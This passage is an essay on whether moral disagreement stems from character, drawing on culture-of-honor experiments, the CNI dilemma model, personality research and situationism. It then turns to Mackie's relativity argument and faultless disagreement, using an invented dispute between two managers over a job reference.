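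| | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fiancé hurts or threatens Larry | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Average rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Average rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

The third experiment, with 148 students, included a game of "chicken". A man six feet three inches tall and weighing 250 pounds walked straight at each student in a corridor where only one of them could pass. Southerners who had just been insulted gave way when he was about 37 inches away, compared with about 108 inches for those who had not been insulted. The insult made little difference to Northerners. Southerners and Northerners did not differ significantly in SAT scores, family income or churchgoing, so intelligence and wealth are unlikely to explain the results.

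Surveys measure moral judgement more directly than students' cortisol levels, which can rise without any judgement that violence is right. According to The University Record's *English cavaliers responsible for Southern predisposition to violence*, 36 per cent of Southerners said that a man could kill to defend his home, compared with 18 per cent of Northerners, although Southerners were no more likely to endorse violence in the abstract. *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor* reports that Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from invented job applicants who had killed someone in a conflict over honour. Southern and Western companies replied more sympathetically than Northern ones. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) adds that Southern employers were kinder to this applicant than to one who had stolen a car when his family was desperate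 for money, while Northern employers treated the two alike.

John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich think this disagreement would probably survive in ideal conditions. They argue that neither side seems irrational, that Southerners don't profit from being quick to fight, and that both sides agree about what counts as an insult. They also cite an unpublished study in which Chinese and American students read about a town where a mob will riot and kill many people unless the authorities punish someone for a murder. The authorities frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right, although both groups gave similar answers about how much the man would suffer and what harm the riots would do.

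Fitzpatrick observes that the Chinese students blamed the townspeople for the innocent man's punishment, which suggests that they cared about his liberty too. Both groups may have valued liberty and social harmony but disagreed about how to trade one off against the other. Fitzpatrick suggests that such disagreements are less of a problem for moral realism. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a dissertation, rejects C. D. Meyers's similar defence of realism, which held that the parties agree about moral values. In Ben and Carla's case, we still need to explain why they make the trade-off differently.

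Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, doubt that the evidence about the South shows that Southerners think violence is permissible where Northerners think it wrong. Southerners may only be readier to forgive it. An employer can write a kind letter to a man who has killed someone and still think the killing was wrong. Fraser and Hauser don't reject the larger argument, but they think a rural Mayan population provides better evidence for it, because its members did not treat harming someone by acting as morally different from harming someone by failing to act.

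Doris and his colleagues may also have dismissed differences in non-moral belief too quickly. In the third experiment, Southerners who had been insulted in front of a witness guessed that the witness thought them less manly, and Northerners hardly did. Surveys suggest that this belief would often be true in the South, where white men were more likely to call someone "not much of a man" for failing to fight. If ignoring an insult harms a man's reputation more there, a Southerner and a Northerner might share a principle about protecting one's reputation and apply it to different circumstances.

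Fitzpatrick's own objection is that nobody in these studies had been asked to reflect. He cites evidence that most moral judgements are quick and automatic, and that people absorb the norms behind them from their community without noticing. Many realists think we discover moral truths by a slower method called *reflective equilibrium*, in which we adjust our particular judgements, principles and other beliefs until they all fit together. A disagreement between people who haven't tried this is weak evidence about whether they would still disagree if they did.

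Smyth answers that hardly anyone reached their moral beliefs through reflective equilibrium, that a realist didn't come to oppose slavery that way either, and that she can't defend her beliefs by guessing that reflection would support them. This is a good reply to someone who claims to know that slavery is wrong because she came to believe it in the right way, but it doesn't show that Northerners and Southerners would still disagree after reflection. Leiter looks instead at philosophers, who have reflected more than most people and still disagree about what makes actions right. Derek Parfit thought it too soon to draw conclusions from their disagreement, because people have pursued moral philosophy independently of religion for a relatively short time.

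All these studies compare groups, so they provide much less evidence about individual character. A quarter of the insulted Southerners did not have the fiancé hurt or threaten Larry, and 41 per cent of the insulted Northerners did. Region can't explain these differences between people from the same region. Character might, but so might a bad morning or a taste for violent stories, and the experimenters saw each student only once. The results do suggest that upbringing can leave a lasting disposition that stays hidden until something provokes it. The Southern students had already moved north, and those who weren't insulted were, if anything, more polite than the Northerners. Ben and Carla might likewise work together for years before someone asks for a reference and they discover that they differ about loyalty.

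### Is bad character a kind of ignorance?

Suppose Ben and Carla continue to disagree after every correction in the first table. One of them might still be ignorant of something moral. If Aristotle and McDowell are right, people need good character to see what a situation requires. Someone of worse character will then fail to see it, and that failure is a form of ignorance. On this argument, when a better person and a worse one disagree, the worse one is morally ignorant even if both know all the relevant non-moral facts.

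The argument assumes that there is a correct view for the worse person to miss. Hardly anyone will object to that assumption about the greedy executor, who starts from the thought that more for himself is better, but it is what's in dispute with Ben and Carla. If morality allows a range of weights for loyalty and both of theirs fall within it, Carla isn't ignorant of the correct weight, because no single weight is correct. Someone who believes that there is a single correct weight may still call one of them ignorant, but can't then use that ignorance as evidence for the belief.

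A claim that Carla is ignorant needs evidence besides the letter, just as a claim about her loyalty does. If she couldn't say who relies on a reference or what they use it for, that would be evidence of ignorance.

It is also doubtful that worse people always see less. A skilled bully often knows better than anyone else which remark will humiliate his victim. McDowell could reply that the bully sees that the remark will hurt but does not see this as a reason to keep quiet. But then the bully's "ignorance" is very close to not caring, and telling him more about his victim's feelings might only help him find a more hurtful remark.

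Whether Carla is missing something also depends on what we think of her sympathy for her friend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that philosophers commonly treat the influence of emotion on moral judgement as a distortion, and cites Peter Singer as an example. Others, including Martha Nussbaum, think emotions can help people understand what matters. Both views are plausible in Carla's case. She knows her friend and has never met his future colleagues, so she may feel too little for them. But a manager who felt nothing for him might not grasp what losing this job would mean to him a month after his parent's death.

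The dispute affects how we should test a disagreement. If emotion distorts judgement, we should ask Carla to judge when she feels calm, but if it informs judgement, calming her down may hide something from her. Smyth thinks that emotion lies behind much moral judgement but denies that this makes the judgements unjustified, since the emotions may be responding to what really matters. We can at least check whether a particular emotion responds to the facts. If Carla learns that her friend has already found a better job, she should feel less sorry for him. If she feels just as sorry, we have some reason to distrust the feeling. Even an emotion that passes this test may be stronger than it should be.

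### A test for Ben and Carla

Ben and Carla could start by *equalizing their information*. Each writes down what they believe about the job, the man and the likely effects of the letter. They should use numbers where they can and avoid words like "unreliable", which may express a moral criticism. Suppose Ben puts the chance of another missed check this year at 5 per cent and Carla puts it at 1, and they settle on 2 after looking at the man's record. If they now agree about the letter, their disagreement was probably factual. If they don't, each should say what they would write if the other's original figure had been right. If Ben would mention the lapse even if the chance of another were one in a thousand, that risk is probably not his main reason.

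Next they *swap roles*. Carla imagines that she is the employer, and then one of the man's new colleagues. Ben imagines that he is the friend and that the letter will decide whether he can pay his rent. Both also imagine that nobody will find out who wrote the letter, so neither has to fear blame. If this is hard to imagine, they could talk to an employer who has relied on a reference like Carla's. Carla may object that she owes her friend something that an employer does not owe him, so she needn't want the same letter from every position. But she should be able to accept that, if she were the employer, another manager might treat her as she proposes to treat this employer.

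They then *allow some time* and, after a month, write new answers without looking at the old ones. A passing mood should be gone by then, and they will have had a chance to compare their verdicts with their principles, as Fitzpatrick recommends. They should discuss the friend's situation again before they answer, in case Carla's sympathy has faded only because she has stopped thinking about him.

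Finally, they *check their consistency* by judging imaginary letters, each with one detail changed. The man is a stranger in one, his parent was never ill in another, the missed check was more serious in a third, and he has a foreign name in a fourth. If Ben's verdict changes with the name, he is probably biased. If Carla leaves out minor lapses for friends in trouble and mentions them for everyone else, she is at least consistent. If her answers follow no pattern, she may have no settled view of loyalty that her character could explain.

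If a stable difference remains after all this, character becomes a more plausible explanation, but Ben and Carla may still disagree about a fact that neither thought to write down. If loyalty explains Carla's judgment, it should also show elsewhere in her life, for example in whether she keeps in touch with a colleague whom everyone else has dropped.

Even if character explains the remaining disagreement, the strong thesis doesn't follow. The test can expose missing information, partiality, haste and inconsistency, but it can't show that either person has given honesty or loyalty its proper weight. R. M. Hare's theory requires people to accept their own moral judgements from everyone's position, but he admitted that a sufficiently fanatical Nazi could do so, sincerely agreeing that he should be killed if he turned out to be Jewish. He could swap roles, wait a month and answer every question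 consistently, and still be wrong. Carla is nothing like him, but she or Ben could also be consistent and mistaken.

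## What do studies of personality and moral judgement show?

If a lasting loyalty explains Carla's letter, people with different lasting dispositions should give reliably different answers to moral questions. Psychologists can test this without deciding whose answers are right. They measure people's personalities with a questionnaire, ask what they would do in a series of dilemmas, and check whether the two sets of answers are correlated.

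The trolley problem, the most popular dilemma, is badly suited to studying how character affects moral judgement. In it, a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a track where it will kill one person. In another, he can stop it by pushing a man off a footbridge. Psychologists usually call the choice to sacrifice the one *utilitarian*, because it produces the most well-being, and the refusal *deontological*, because it obeys a rule against killing.

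People who score high on psychopathy, a trait that includes callousness, manipulativeness and lack of remorse, choose the sacrifice more often than others do. Saying yes to pushing the man could mean that they care more about saving lives or that they care less about causing harm. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, think the second explanation is more likely.

A refusal to push is ambiguous too, because obeying the rule against killing in the trolley problem always means doing nothing. Suppose instead that the man is about to fall off the bridge, his body will stop the trolley, and the bystander could save him by grabbing his arm. Someone who refuses to push because killing is wrong will probably grab the arm, but someone who just dislikes interfering may not.

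### Four versions of each dilemma

Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model in 2017 to separate these possibilities. It uses four versions of each dilemma to estimate a person's sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I).

In one dilemma, the participant is the director of a hospital in a developing country where a foreign student has caught a rare virus. In two versions, the director can stop the virus from spreading by giving the student a medicine that will kill her. The virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes stomach cramps in the other. A norm against killing forbids giving the medicine in both, but giving it does more good than harm only when the virus is deadly. In the remaining two versions, the student will die unless the director takes her out of quarantine and sends her home, which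 may spread the virus. A norm of saving lives requires sending her home in both, but doing so does more good than harm only when the virus causes cramps.

The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences. If it doesn't, then with probability N it follows the norm. If it follows neither, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I. The chance that someone acts is therefore:

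- norm forbids, benefits exceed costs: C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- norm forbids, costs exceed benefits: (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- norm requires, benefits exceed costs: C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)
- norm requires, costs exceed benefits: (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Researchers count how often people choose to act in each version, then find the values of C, N and I that best fit those counts.

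Nora, an invented person, has C = 0.3, N = 0.7 and I = 0.5, so her chance of taking a forbidden but beneficial action is 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.405. Colin, also invented, has C = 0.6, N = 0.2 and I = 0.5, so his chance is 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.76. A third invented person, Max, cares about consequences as much as Nora does, hardly cares about norms, and likes to act (C = 0.3, N = 0.1, I = 0.27).

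| Chance of acting | Nora | Colin | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, benefits exceed costs | 0.405 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Forbidden, costs exceed benefits | 0.105 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Required, benefits exceed costs | 0.895 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Required, costs exceed benefits | 0.595 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

The trolley problem corresponds to the first row, where Colin and Max look identical. In the second row, where killing the student would only spare other people some cramps, Colin gives her the medicine 16 per cent of the time and Max 46 per cent.

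Colin's C of 0.6 is an estimate of how often his answers follow the consequences. It doesn't measure how much a life counts for him against a promise, so it isn't a weight in the sense used so far, and neither is N. Gawronski and Ng also stress that the model describes patterns of answers, not the thoughts behind them. If someone wrote a version of the test about job references, Anna and Ben could get the same scores, although only Ben sees a conflict.

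### Which traits go with which answers?

Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies that used the model, with 16,532 participants. In the pooled results, psychopathy correlated −.45 with N, −.15 with C and −.16 with I, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. People high in psychopathy are therefore more like Max than like Colin. If anything, they are slightly less responsive to consequences than other people, although they make more "utilitarian" choices in the trolley problem.

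The link with N is the best supported of the three. Li, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths*, tested 869 Chinese students and compared roughly the top and bottom fifths on psychopathy. The high scorers chose the sacrifice more often and had a lower N, but the groups did not differ significantly in C or I.

Individual character can explain these answers only if they are also stable over time. In a study of 195 American online workers, scores taken a month apart correlated at .81 for C and .84 for N, but only at .41 for I. The correlation for I was lower partly because people's answers were not very consistent even within one sitting. A passing mood is unlikely to explain someone's C or N score, though it could explain much of their I score.

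Researchers have also compared C, N and I with scores on two standard personality questionnaires. The Big Five covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. HEXACO has six traits, including honesty-humility, which combines sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed. The table gives the main results, along with those for *moral identity*, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image.

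| Trait | Participants | Higher scorers had |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 195 and 240 American online workers | Higher C, N and I |
| Extraversion | The same two samples | Higher C |
| Agreeableness | The same two samples and 250 American students | Higher N |
| Honesty-humility | 142 and 249 Germans; 273 and 270 American online workers | Higher N |
| Moral identity | 161, 177, 196 and 189 American online workers | Higher C and higher N |

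The student results are the reason for caution. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, and only the link between agreeableness and N appeared in the student sample. Gawronski and Ng suggest that the other links did not appear because the students answered less consistently and differed too little from one another. That may be right, but we would see the same result if the links with openness and extraversion held only for the kind of person who takes surveys online. The evidence is stronger for the links between N and both agreeableness and honesty-humility.

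Leaving out the student sample, the significant correlations with Big Five and HEXACO traits ranged from .18 to .46 in size, and those with political views from .12 to .13. Liberals were slightly more sensitive to consequences than conservatives, and the two groups did not differ in N or I. If we pick two people at random and both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of .46 means that the person with more of the trait will also have the higher score on the dilemmas about 65 per cent of the time. The figure is 56 per cent for a correlation of .18 and 54 per cent for .13. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so even the trait with the strongest correlation is a poor guide to how any particular pair will differ.

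People with a stronger moral identity, meaning those who care more about being moral, are more sensitive to both consequences and norms. In a trolley question, sensitivity to consequences pushes them towards sacrificing one person to save several, while sensitivity to norms pushes them away from it. The two effects can cancel out, so a researcher who used only trolley questions might wrongly conclude that caring about morality makes no difference.

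In a follow-up to the political studies, Gawronski and Ng asked American liberals and conservatives to predict how a typical member of each group would answer. Both groups expected their own side to respect moral norms considerably more than the other side, but their actual answers showed no such difference. Neither group predicted the small difference that did exist in C. When Ben suspects that Carla cares less about honesty than he does, he may be making the same mistake.

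Another study tested whether people high in psychopathy have different moral standards or just misjudge everyone else's. Some of the 337 participants said whether they personally found each action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathy affected only personal standards, it should have been unrelated to the answers about society, but it was related to N in both sets of answers. So the difference seems to come partly from the person's own standards and partly from a mistake about what other people think, which is a kind of non-moral ignorance.

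Poor reasoning does not look like the main explanation either. Gawronski and Ng pooled studies that measured people's tendency to reflect or that made reflection harder, for example by rushing participants. More reflection went with slightly higher C (.08) and N (.12). Both links are much weaker than the one between psychopathy and N, although people who tend to reflect more do not necessarily reason better.

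### Did everyone read the dilemmas the same way?

The CNI model assumes that the researchers know which norm applies in each version and which outcome is worse. In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2020) argue that participants often disagree with the researchers about both. In one dilemma, guerrillas will behead a journalist unless someone approves a ransom, which the guerrillas will spend on weapons. The researchers count approval as obeying a norm because it saves the journalist, but a participant may think the relevant norm is never to pay kidnappers.

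Baron and Goodwin also doubt that anyone can turn a forbidden action into a required one without changing anything else. In one version of another dilemma, the participant is a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs. In the reversed version, she could stop a colleague from doing so. The norm against killing is probably stronger than the norm of stopping a killer, and interfering with a colleague has consequences of its own. They add that a preference for inaction should not count as separate from deontology, since "first, do no harm" is a deontological rule that tells people not to act.

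Gawronski and Ng accept that doing nothing can express a moral rule, but they keep N and I separate because different factors affect them. On the main point, they reply that the model measures whether answers conform to a rule, not whether people have the rule in mind. Someone's answers may fit the norm against killing even if he never thinks about norms. In a check of the individual dilemmas, people's answers responded to the changes as intended, except in the ransom case, which Gawronski and Ng say researchers should drop.

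This reply defends the model as a description of answers, but it makes the results less useful for explaining disagreement. In a second paper, Baron and Goodwin (2021) suggest that traits such as psychopathy may affect how people interpret ambiguous dilemmas. Max's 46 per cent in the second row would then have a different explanation. Perhaps he would give the student the medicine because he imagines that an epidemic of cramps would shut the hospital. If so, he and Colin disagree about what would happen, and they may care equally about norms.

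Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, raise a related problem. In the model, anyone who answers according to the consequences has judged them correctly. Suppose Colin always tries to do the most good but sometimes misjudges which option that is. His mistakes will lower his C in the model, as if he cared less about the consequences. A low C can therefore reflect either a lack of concern for consequences or a lack of skill in judging them, and we need to know which to tell whether two people reason equally well.

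The scores also depend on the order of the steps, and nothing in the data requires C to come before N. If we put N first, the same answers give Nora an N of 0.49 and a C of 0.59, so she appears to be guided a little more by consequences than by norms. Colin's scores become 0.08 and 0.65. His N is still much lower than Nora's, but the gap between them in C shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06. Gawronski and Ng report that all the findings of the original 2017 article held up when researchers reversed the order. That is reassuring about those findings, but it would be unwise to conclude from Nora's scores that she cares more than twice as much about norms as about consequences.

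Some smaller findings have been harder to replicate. An earlier study of 197 Chinese students linked chronic stress to a stronger preference for inaction. A newer preregistered study of 164 people, *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*, reported no significant link between stress and C, N or I, although a sample of that size could easily miss a weak one.

Finally, all the dilemmas concern harm and care. Gawronski and Ng doubt that the method would work well for other moral subjects, because people agree less about the norms in those areas. No CNI score measures loyalty, the issue that divides Ben and Carla.

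### Measuring what people notice

In every study so far, participants are told what is at stake, so they don't have to notice for themselves, for example, that the student will die. If Murdoch and Blum are right that people often differ in what they notice before they start to deliberate, these studies don't measure much of character's influence.

Much of the field has the same limitation. In *To kill or not to kill*, Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 studies of tests that involve life-and-death decisions. They judged two of the tests, the Defining Issues Test and the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, sound but narrow, and found little research on how the different tests relate to each other. In the first, people read a dilemma and pick the most important considerations from a list. In the second, they rate how far they agree with general statements about harm and the greater good. Neither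 measures whether a person would help someone in need.

Scott Reynolds tried to measure noticing more directly in "Moral Attentiveness: Who Pays Attention to the Moral Aspects of Life?" (2008). He defined *moral attentiveness* as the extent to which someone habitually perceives and considers moral elements in their experience. His questionnaire has a perceptual part, with questions such as whether people face several ethical dilemmas on a typical day, and a reflective part, with questions such as whether they often think about the ethical side of their decisions. Reynolds found that more attentive people recalled and reported more morally relevant behaviour.

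Separating noticing from reflecting is helpful, but people can't reliably report what they overlook. A man who never notices that he interrupts women will not report it. A high score isn't always a good sign either, since an over-scrupulous person finds dilemmas everywhere. McDowell's virtuous person, who sees at once what to do, might truthfully report few dilemmas. Anna would therefore get a low score whether she saw at once what to do or failed to notice the moral conflict.

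Tests of *moral sensitivity* avoid some of these problems by not pointing out the moral issue. The psychologist James Rest treated sensitivity as the first of four components of moral behaviour, before judgement, motivation and the strength to carry a decision through. Muriel Bebeau, working with Rest and others, developed a test in which dental students listen to recorded conversations between dentists and patients and respond as if they were the dentist. Raters then score how well each student recognised the ethical problem. These scores correlated only modestly with scores on the Defining Issues Test, as we would expect if noticing and weighing are partly separate abilities.

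However, a dental student may miss a problem because she is inexperienced, and training can improve her score. To connect sensitivity with character, researchers need to compare people with similar training. *Revelation of the mediation role of moral sensitivity on safety attitude* examines whether moral sensitivity links critical-care nurses' personalities to their attitudes to patient safety.

A good study of cases like Ben and Carla's would hide the conflict in an ordinary task. Managers might read a personnel file and draft a reference, and only afterwards say what they had noticed and how much each thing mattered. Researchers could then distinguish a manager who never mentioned the dying parent from one who mentioned it but gave it no weight, even if both had written the same letter.

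### Personality and philosophical intuitions

Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely extended this kind of research to philosophical questions. In a 2009 study, they asked people about someone who does wrong in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens. Extraverts were more likely than introverts to say that he acted freely and was responsible. In "The Philosophical Personality Argument" (2012), they argued that findings like this threaten philosophers' common practice of treating their intuitions about cases as evidence for truths that do not depend on anyone's mind. If a philosopher finds an answer obvious partly because she is extraverted, and extraversion has nothing to do with the truth about free will, her intuition is weaker evidence than she supposed.

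Geoffrey Holtzman criticized this line of argument in "Do Personality Effects Mean Philosophy Is Intrinsically Subjective?" (2013). There are good reasons to resist a subjectivist conclusion. Two groups can differ on average and still largely agree. If extraverts rate the man's responsibility at 5.5 out of 7 on average and introverts at 4.8, most people in both groups may still think he is responsible. There may also be a right answer even if people's answers vary with personality. In Aristotle's comparison, food tastes bitter to sick people, but that doesn't make its taste a matter of opinion.

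Feltz and Cokely can reply that we have ways to find out who is sick but no comparable way to find out whether extraverts or introverts are better judges of free will. Their argument is therefore stronger as a warning against relying on one's own intuitions than as a case that philosophical questions have no answers.

### From traits to character

Even a reliable link between a trait and a judgement doesn't show that the trait caused the judgement. In a study of 200 American students, those with naturally higher testosterone were less sensitive to norms. But when the researchers gave some students testosterone and others a placebo, those who received the hormone became more sensitive to norms, so something else must have explained the original link. Researchers can't check most personality findings in this way, because they can't assign people a level of a trait such as agreeableness.

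Some links may also be partly true by definition. Psychopathy questionnaires include questions about callousness, and N measures reluctance to cause harm and readiness to prevent it. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale includes direct questions about whether people accept harming some people to help others, so its correlation of −.44 with N is hardly evidence of what causes N.

The coin-tossing studies are more informative, because they compare answers to dilemmas with a different kind of behaviour. American online workers predicted 70 coin tosses and reported their own success, so they could easily lie. In one study the three best performers would each win $50, and in the other every correct prediction earned ten cents for charity. In both, people with a lower N were more likely to report suspiciously good luck. Answers to dilemmas about viruses and organ transplants thus helped predict cheating.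 A higher C did not predict lying for charity, although one might expect people who care about the greater good to be tempted.

A personality score is still not a measure of virtue. An agreeable manager might leave out the missed check because he cares about his friend or because he can't bear to upset anyone. A questionnaire may also give the same score to someone who is never tempted to take a bribe and someone who struggles to refuse each time, though Aristotle would distinguish them. A higher score isn't always better, either. People who score higher on openness tend to be more sensitive to norms and consequences, but they also tend to have a stronger preference for inaction, which isn't a virtue in itself.

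Some philosophers doubt that there is much character to measure, a challenge known as *situationism*. Gilbert Harman, in "Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology" (1999), argued that people explain behaviour by character when they should look to the situation, and that character in the ordinary sense may not exist. John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), argued more cautiously that few people have broad traits, such as honesty or compassion, that hold across very different situations. He allowed that people have narrower traits, so someone may be reliably honest in examinations but not on his tax return.

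Situationists often cite a 1973 study in which John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building. Some were to speak about the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent offered some help, compared with 45 per cent of those who were slightly pressed for time and 10 per cent of those who were late. Measures of the students' type of religiosity did not predict who would stop.

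Defenders of character reply that a single action is a poor test of a trait. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal. A child's behaviour on one test correlated with his behaviour on another at only about .23. But by a standard formula, if single tests correlate at .23, the average of nine tests will correlate with the average of nine similar tests at (9 × .23) / (1 + 8 × .23), or about .73. Averaging also helps to explain why C and N, which summarize dozens of answers, are so stable over a month.

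Doris could accept the calculation and still point out that we usually want to know what someone will do on a particular occasion. He could also say that the stability of C and N shows only that people give similar answers to similar questions. The link with cheating at coin tosses shows somewhat more, but it covers only two situations.

Gopal Sreenivasan instead replies that the children may not have seen the tests as the experimenters did. A boy who never copies from a classmate may pocket change left on a table because he thinks nobody owns it. The experimenters would call him inconsistent, but he may consistently avoid what he considers dishonest. To find out, they would have had to ask him what he thought he was doing.

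Others reply that true virtue is rare, so experiments on ordinary people cannot show that it does not exist. This protects Aristotle's ideal but does little to explain why two ordinary managers disagree. The weak thesis requires only lasting differences, not broad virtues, so the narrow traits that Doris accepts would be enough. If Carla is reliably protective of colleagues in trouble but fairly indifferent to her cousins, her protectiveness could still explain her letter.

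The situationists are right that circumstances can produce the same differences as character. In two experiments with American students, those who heard happy music while they judged the dilemmas became less sensitive to norms. Darley and Batson thought that being a few minutes late kept some students from noticing that the man might need help, and left others torn between stopping for him and keeping their promise to the experimenter. If Ben wrote his letter ten minutes before a deadline and Carla had all afternoon, we should ask Ben to write another with more time before we judge his character.

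## Does disagreement rooted in character count against objective moral truth?

Suppose that Ben and Carla have passed every test for ignorance, bias and haste, but still disagree about the letter because of a lasting difference in loyalty. Moral realists believe in objective moral truths, but if Carla's loyalty is enough to explain her view, it isn't clear that any such truth helped to form it.

J. L. Mackie gave the best-known version of this worry in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), where he called it the argument from relativity. He began with the variation in moral codes between societies and periods, and between groups within one society. He found it more plausible that these codes reflect people's ways of life than that they express perceptions of objective values, "most of them seriously inadequate and badly distorted". In his example, people approve of monogamy because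 they live monogamously, not the other way round. Mackie attributed scientific disagreement, by contrast, to speculative conclusions drawn from inadequate evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* adds that he also wanted to explain why moral disagreements are often unusually hard to resolve.

Ben and Carla have much the same way of life, so that can't explain why they disagree, but we can appeal to character instead. On this version of the argument, Carla's moral view reflects her loyal character rather than a perception of how much discretion towards friends objectively matters. A realist has to say instead that there is a truth about the letter and that at least one of them has a distorted view of it.

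### What the explanation leaves open

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its entry on moral disagreement, Mackie's explanation is compatible with moral facts. People might approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, whether or not monogamy is objectively right. Similarly, a man may believe that his town's team won the cup in 1950 only because his father always said so, but the team may still have won.

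Explaining moral disagreement without moral facts doesn't show that there are none, but it could still weaken the case for realism. Some realists argue that people have come to agree about slavery because they have discovered that it is wrong. If character and ways of life also explained this agreement, and why people form moral beliefs at all, we might have no reason left to believe in moral facts. Gilbert Harman argued along these lines. But that argument needs a general theory of moral belief, and disagreement is only a small part of the evidence for such a theory.

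Realists can also use differences of character to explain disagreement. *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (Enoch 2008) lists explanations that a realist can accept, including that some people are more sensitive than others to other people's feelings. Carla's greater loyalty could therefore explain why she saw something Ben missed, or why she made a mistake.

To count directly against realism, the argument needs a premise about our access to moral facts. The philosopher David Wiggins supplied a suitable one, that if something is true, people will tend to agree about it in favourable circumstances. If Ben and Carla are in favourable circumstances and still disagree, it would follow that there is no truth about the letter. (Wiggins did not share Mackie's conclusion. Wiggins (2005), in *Objectivity in ethics; two difficulties, two responses*, took Mackie's argument as a challenge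 to study the resources of ethical thinking more closely.)

A realist could reply that people can know some moral truths in favourable circumstances, and that Ben and Carla's circumstances are not favourable enough. This is more attractive than replying that moral truths may be beyond our reach, because few want to defend truths that nobody can know.

Whether Ben and Carla are in favourable circumstances depends on whether those circumstances include having a good character. If good character isn't required, the premise that people in favourable circumstances would agree about any objective moral truths implies that a cruel person with enough information and time would come to agree with a kind one about them. Aristotle and McDowell would reject that, and Mackie gives them no reason to accept it. If good character is required, Ben and Carla's disagreement is no evidence against moral truth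 until we know that both have it, and the realist has to explain how we could find that out.

### Four views of Ben and Carla

Ben believes that any manager in this position ought to mention the missed check, and Carla believes that this is false. If each were speaking only about their own letter, as Winch suggested, they might not contradict each other. Could they disagree about this general claim without either being at fault?

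In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2004) calls a disagreement faultless when one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, Felicity thinks the reverse, and both know the paintings well. Most people would say that neither is mistaken.

There is a short proof that Ben and Carla cannot disagree without one of them making a mistake. If managers ought to mention the check, Carla believes something untrue. If it is not true that they ought to, Ben does. Either way, one of them believes something untrue and, if that is a mistake, has made one. The same proof works for Matisse and Picasso.

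| | Do Ben and Carla contradict each other? | Must at least one be mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | Yes | Yes |
| Relativist | Not if they have different standards | No |
| Defender of faultless disagreement | Yes | No |
| Expressivist | Their attitudes clash | No |

The realist accepts the proof. This fits how Ben and Carla behave, since they check each other's information and look for bias, as people do when they think a question has a right answer. But the realist then has to explain what the mistaken one did wrong. Some realists answer that a person can form a false belief without being at fault. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends this idea in general, and *Faultless Moral Disagreement* defends it for ethics. For example, a careful jury can convict an innocent man because a witness lied. But nobody has lied to Ben or Carla, and they have the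 same evidence. Kölbel finds it puzzling that someone could understand the question, have all the relevant information, reason flawlessly and still arrive at a false belief.

Crispin Wright tried to avoid the puzzle by giving up part of classical logic. He would deny that Ben and Carla are both free of error, but also refuse to say that one of them has made a mistake. Kölbel objects that if another realist insists that one of them is wrong, Wright can't contradict her and can only keep quiet.

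A realist can also say that the case is *indeterminate*, meaning that no fact settles whether the manager ought to mention the check. Enoch's realism requires only that some moral truths be objective, so it allows some cases to be indeterminate. But Ben thinks managers definitely ought to mention the check and Carla thinks they definitely need not, so if the case is indeterminate, both are wrong. Enoch complains that the realist then has two mistakes to explain instead of one. We might also expect people as careful as Ben and Carla to notice the indeterminacy and stop arguing. And if most serious moral disputes were indeterminate, a realist would have few objective moral truths left to defend.

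A relativist thinks a moral claim is true or false only relative to a set of moral standards. In the simplest version of this view, Ben means that *his* standards require managers to mention the check, and Carla means that hers don't. If their characters give them different standards, both can be right, and it is no surprise that information didn't settle the matter. Carla could still be wrong about what her own standards imply.

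On this relativist view, Ben and Carla no longer seem to disagree. If Ben says "I'm from Leeds" and Carla says "I'm not", neither has contradicted the other. G. E. Moore made this objection to a similar view in 1912. The relativist could answer that moral standards belong to a community, and that people who share them can contradict each other. But Ben and Carla come from the same community. If its standards settle the question, one of them is wrong, just as the realist said. To say that both are right, the relativist has to claim that they have different standards, and then has to explain their conflict by something other than their beliefs, perhaps their attitudes.

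Kölbel wants to keep both the contradiction and the absence of fault. He thinks the same claim can be true relative to one person's standards and false relative to another's, and that a person makes a mistake only by believing something untrue by her own standards. Ben and Carla can then each correctly call the other's belief false, though neither has made a mistake. This view fits what most people would say about Olivia and Felicity better than realism or simple relativism does.

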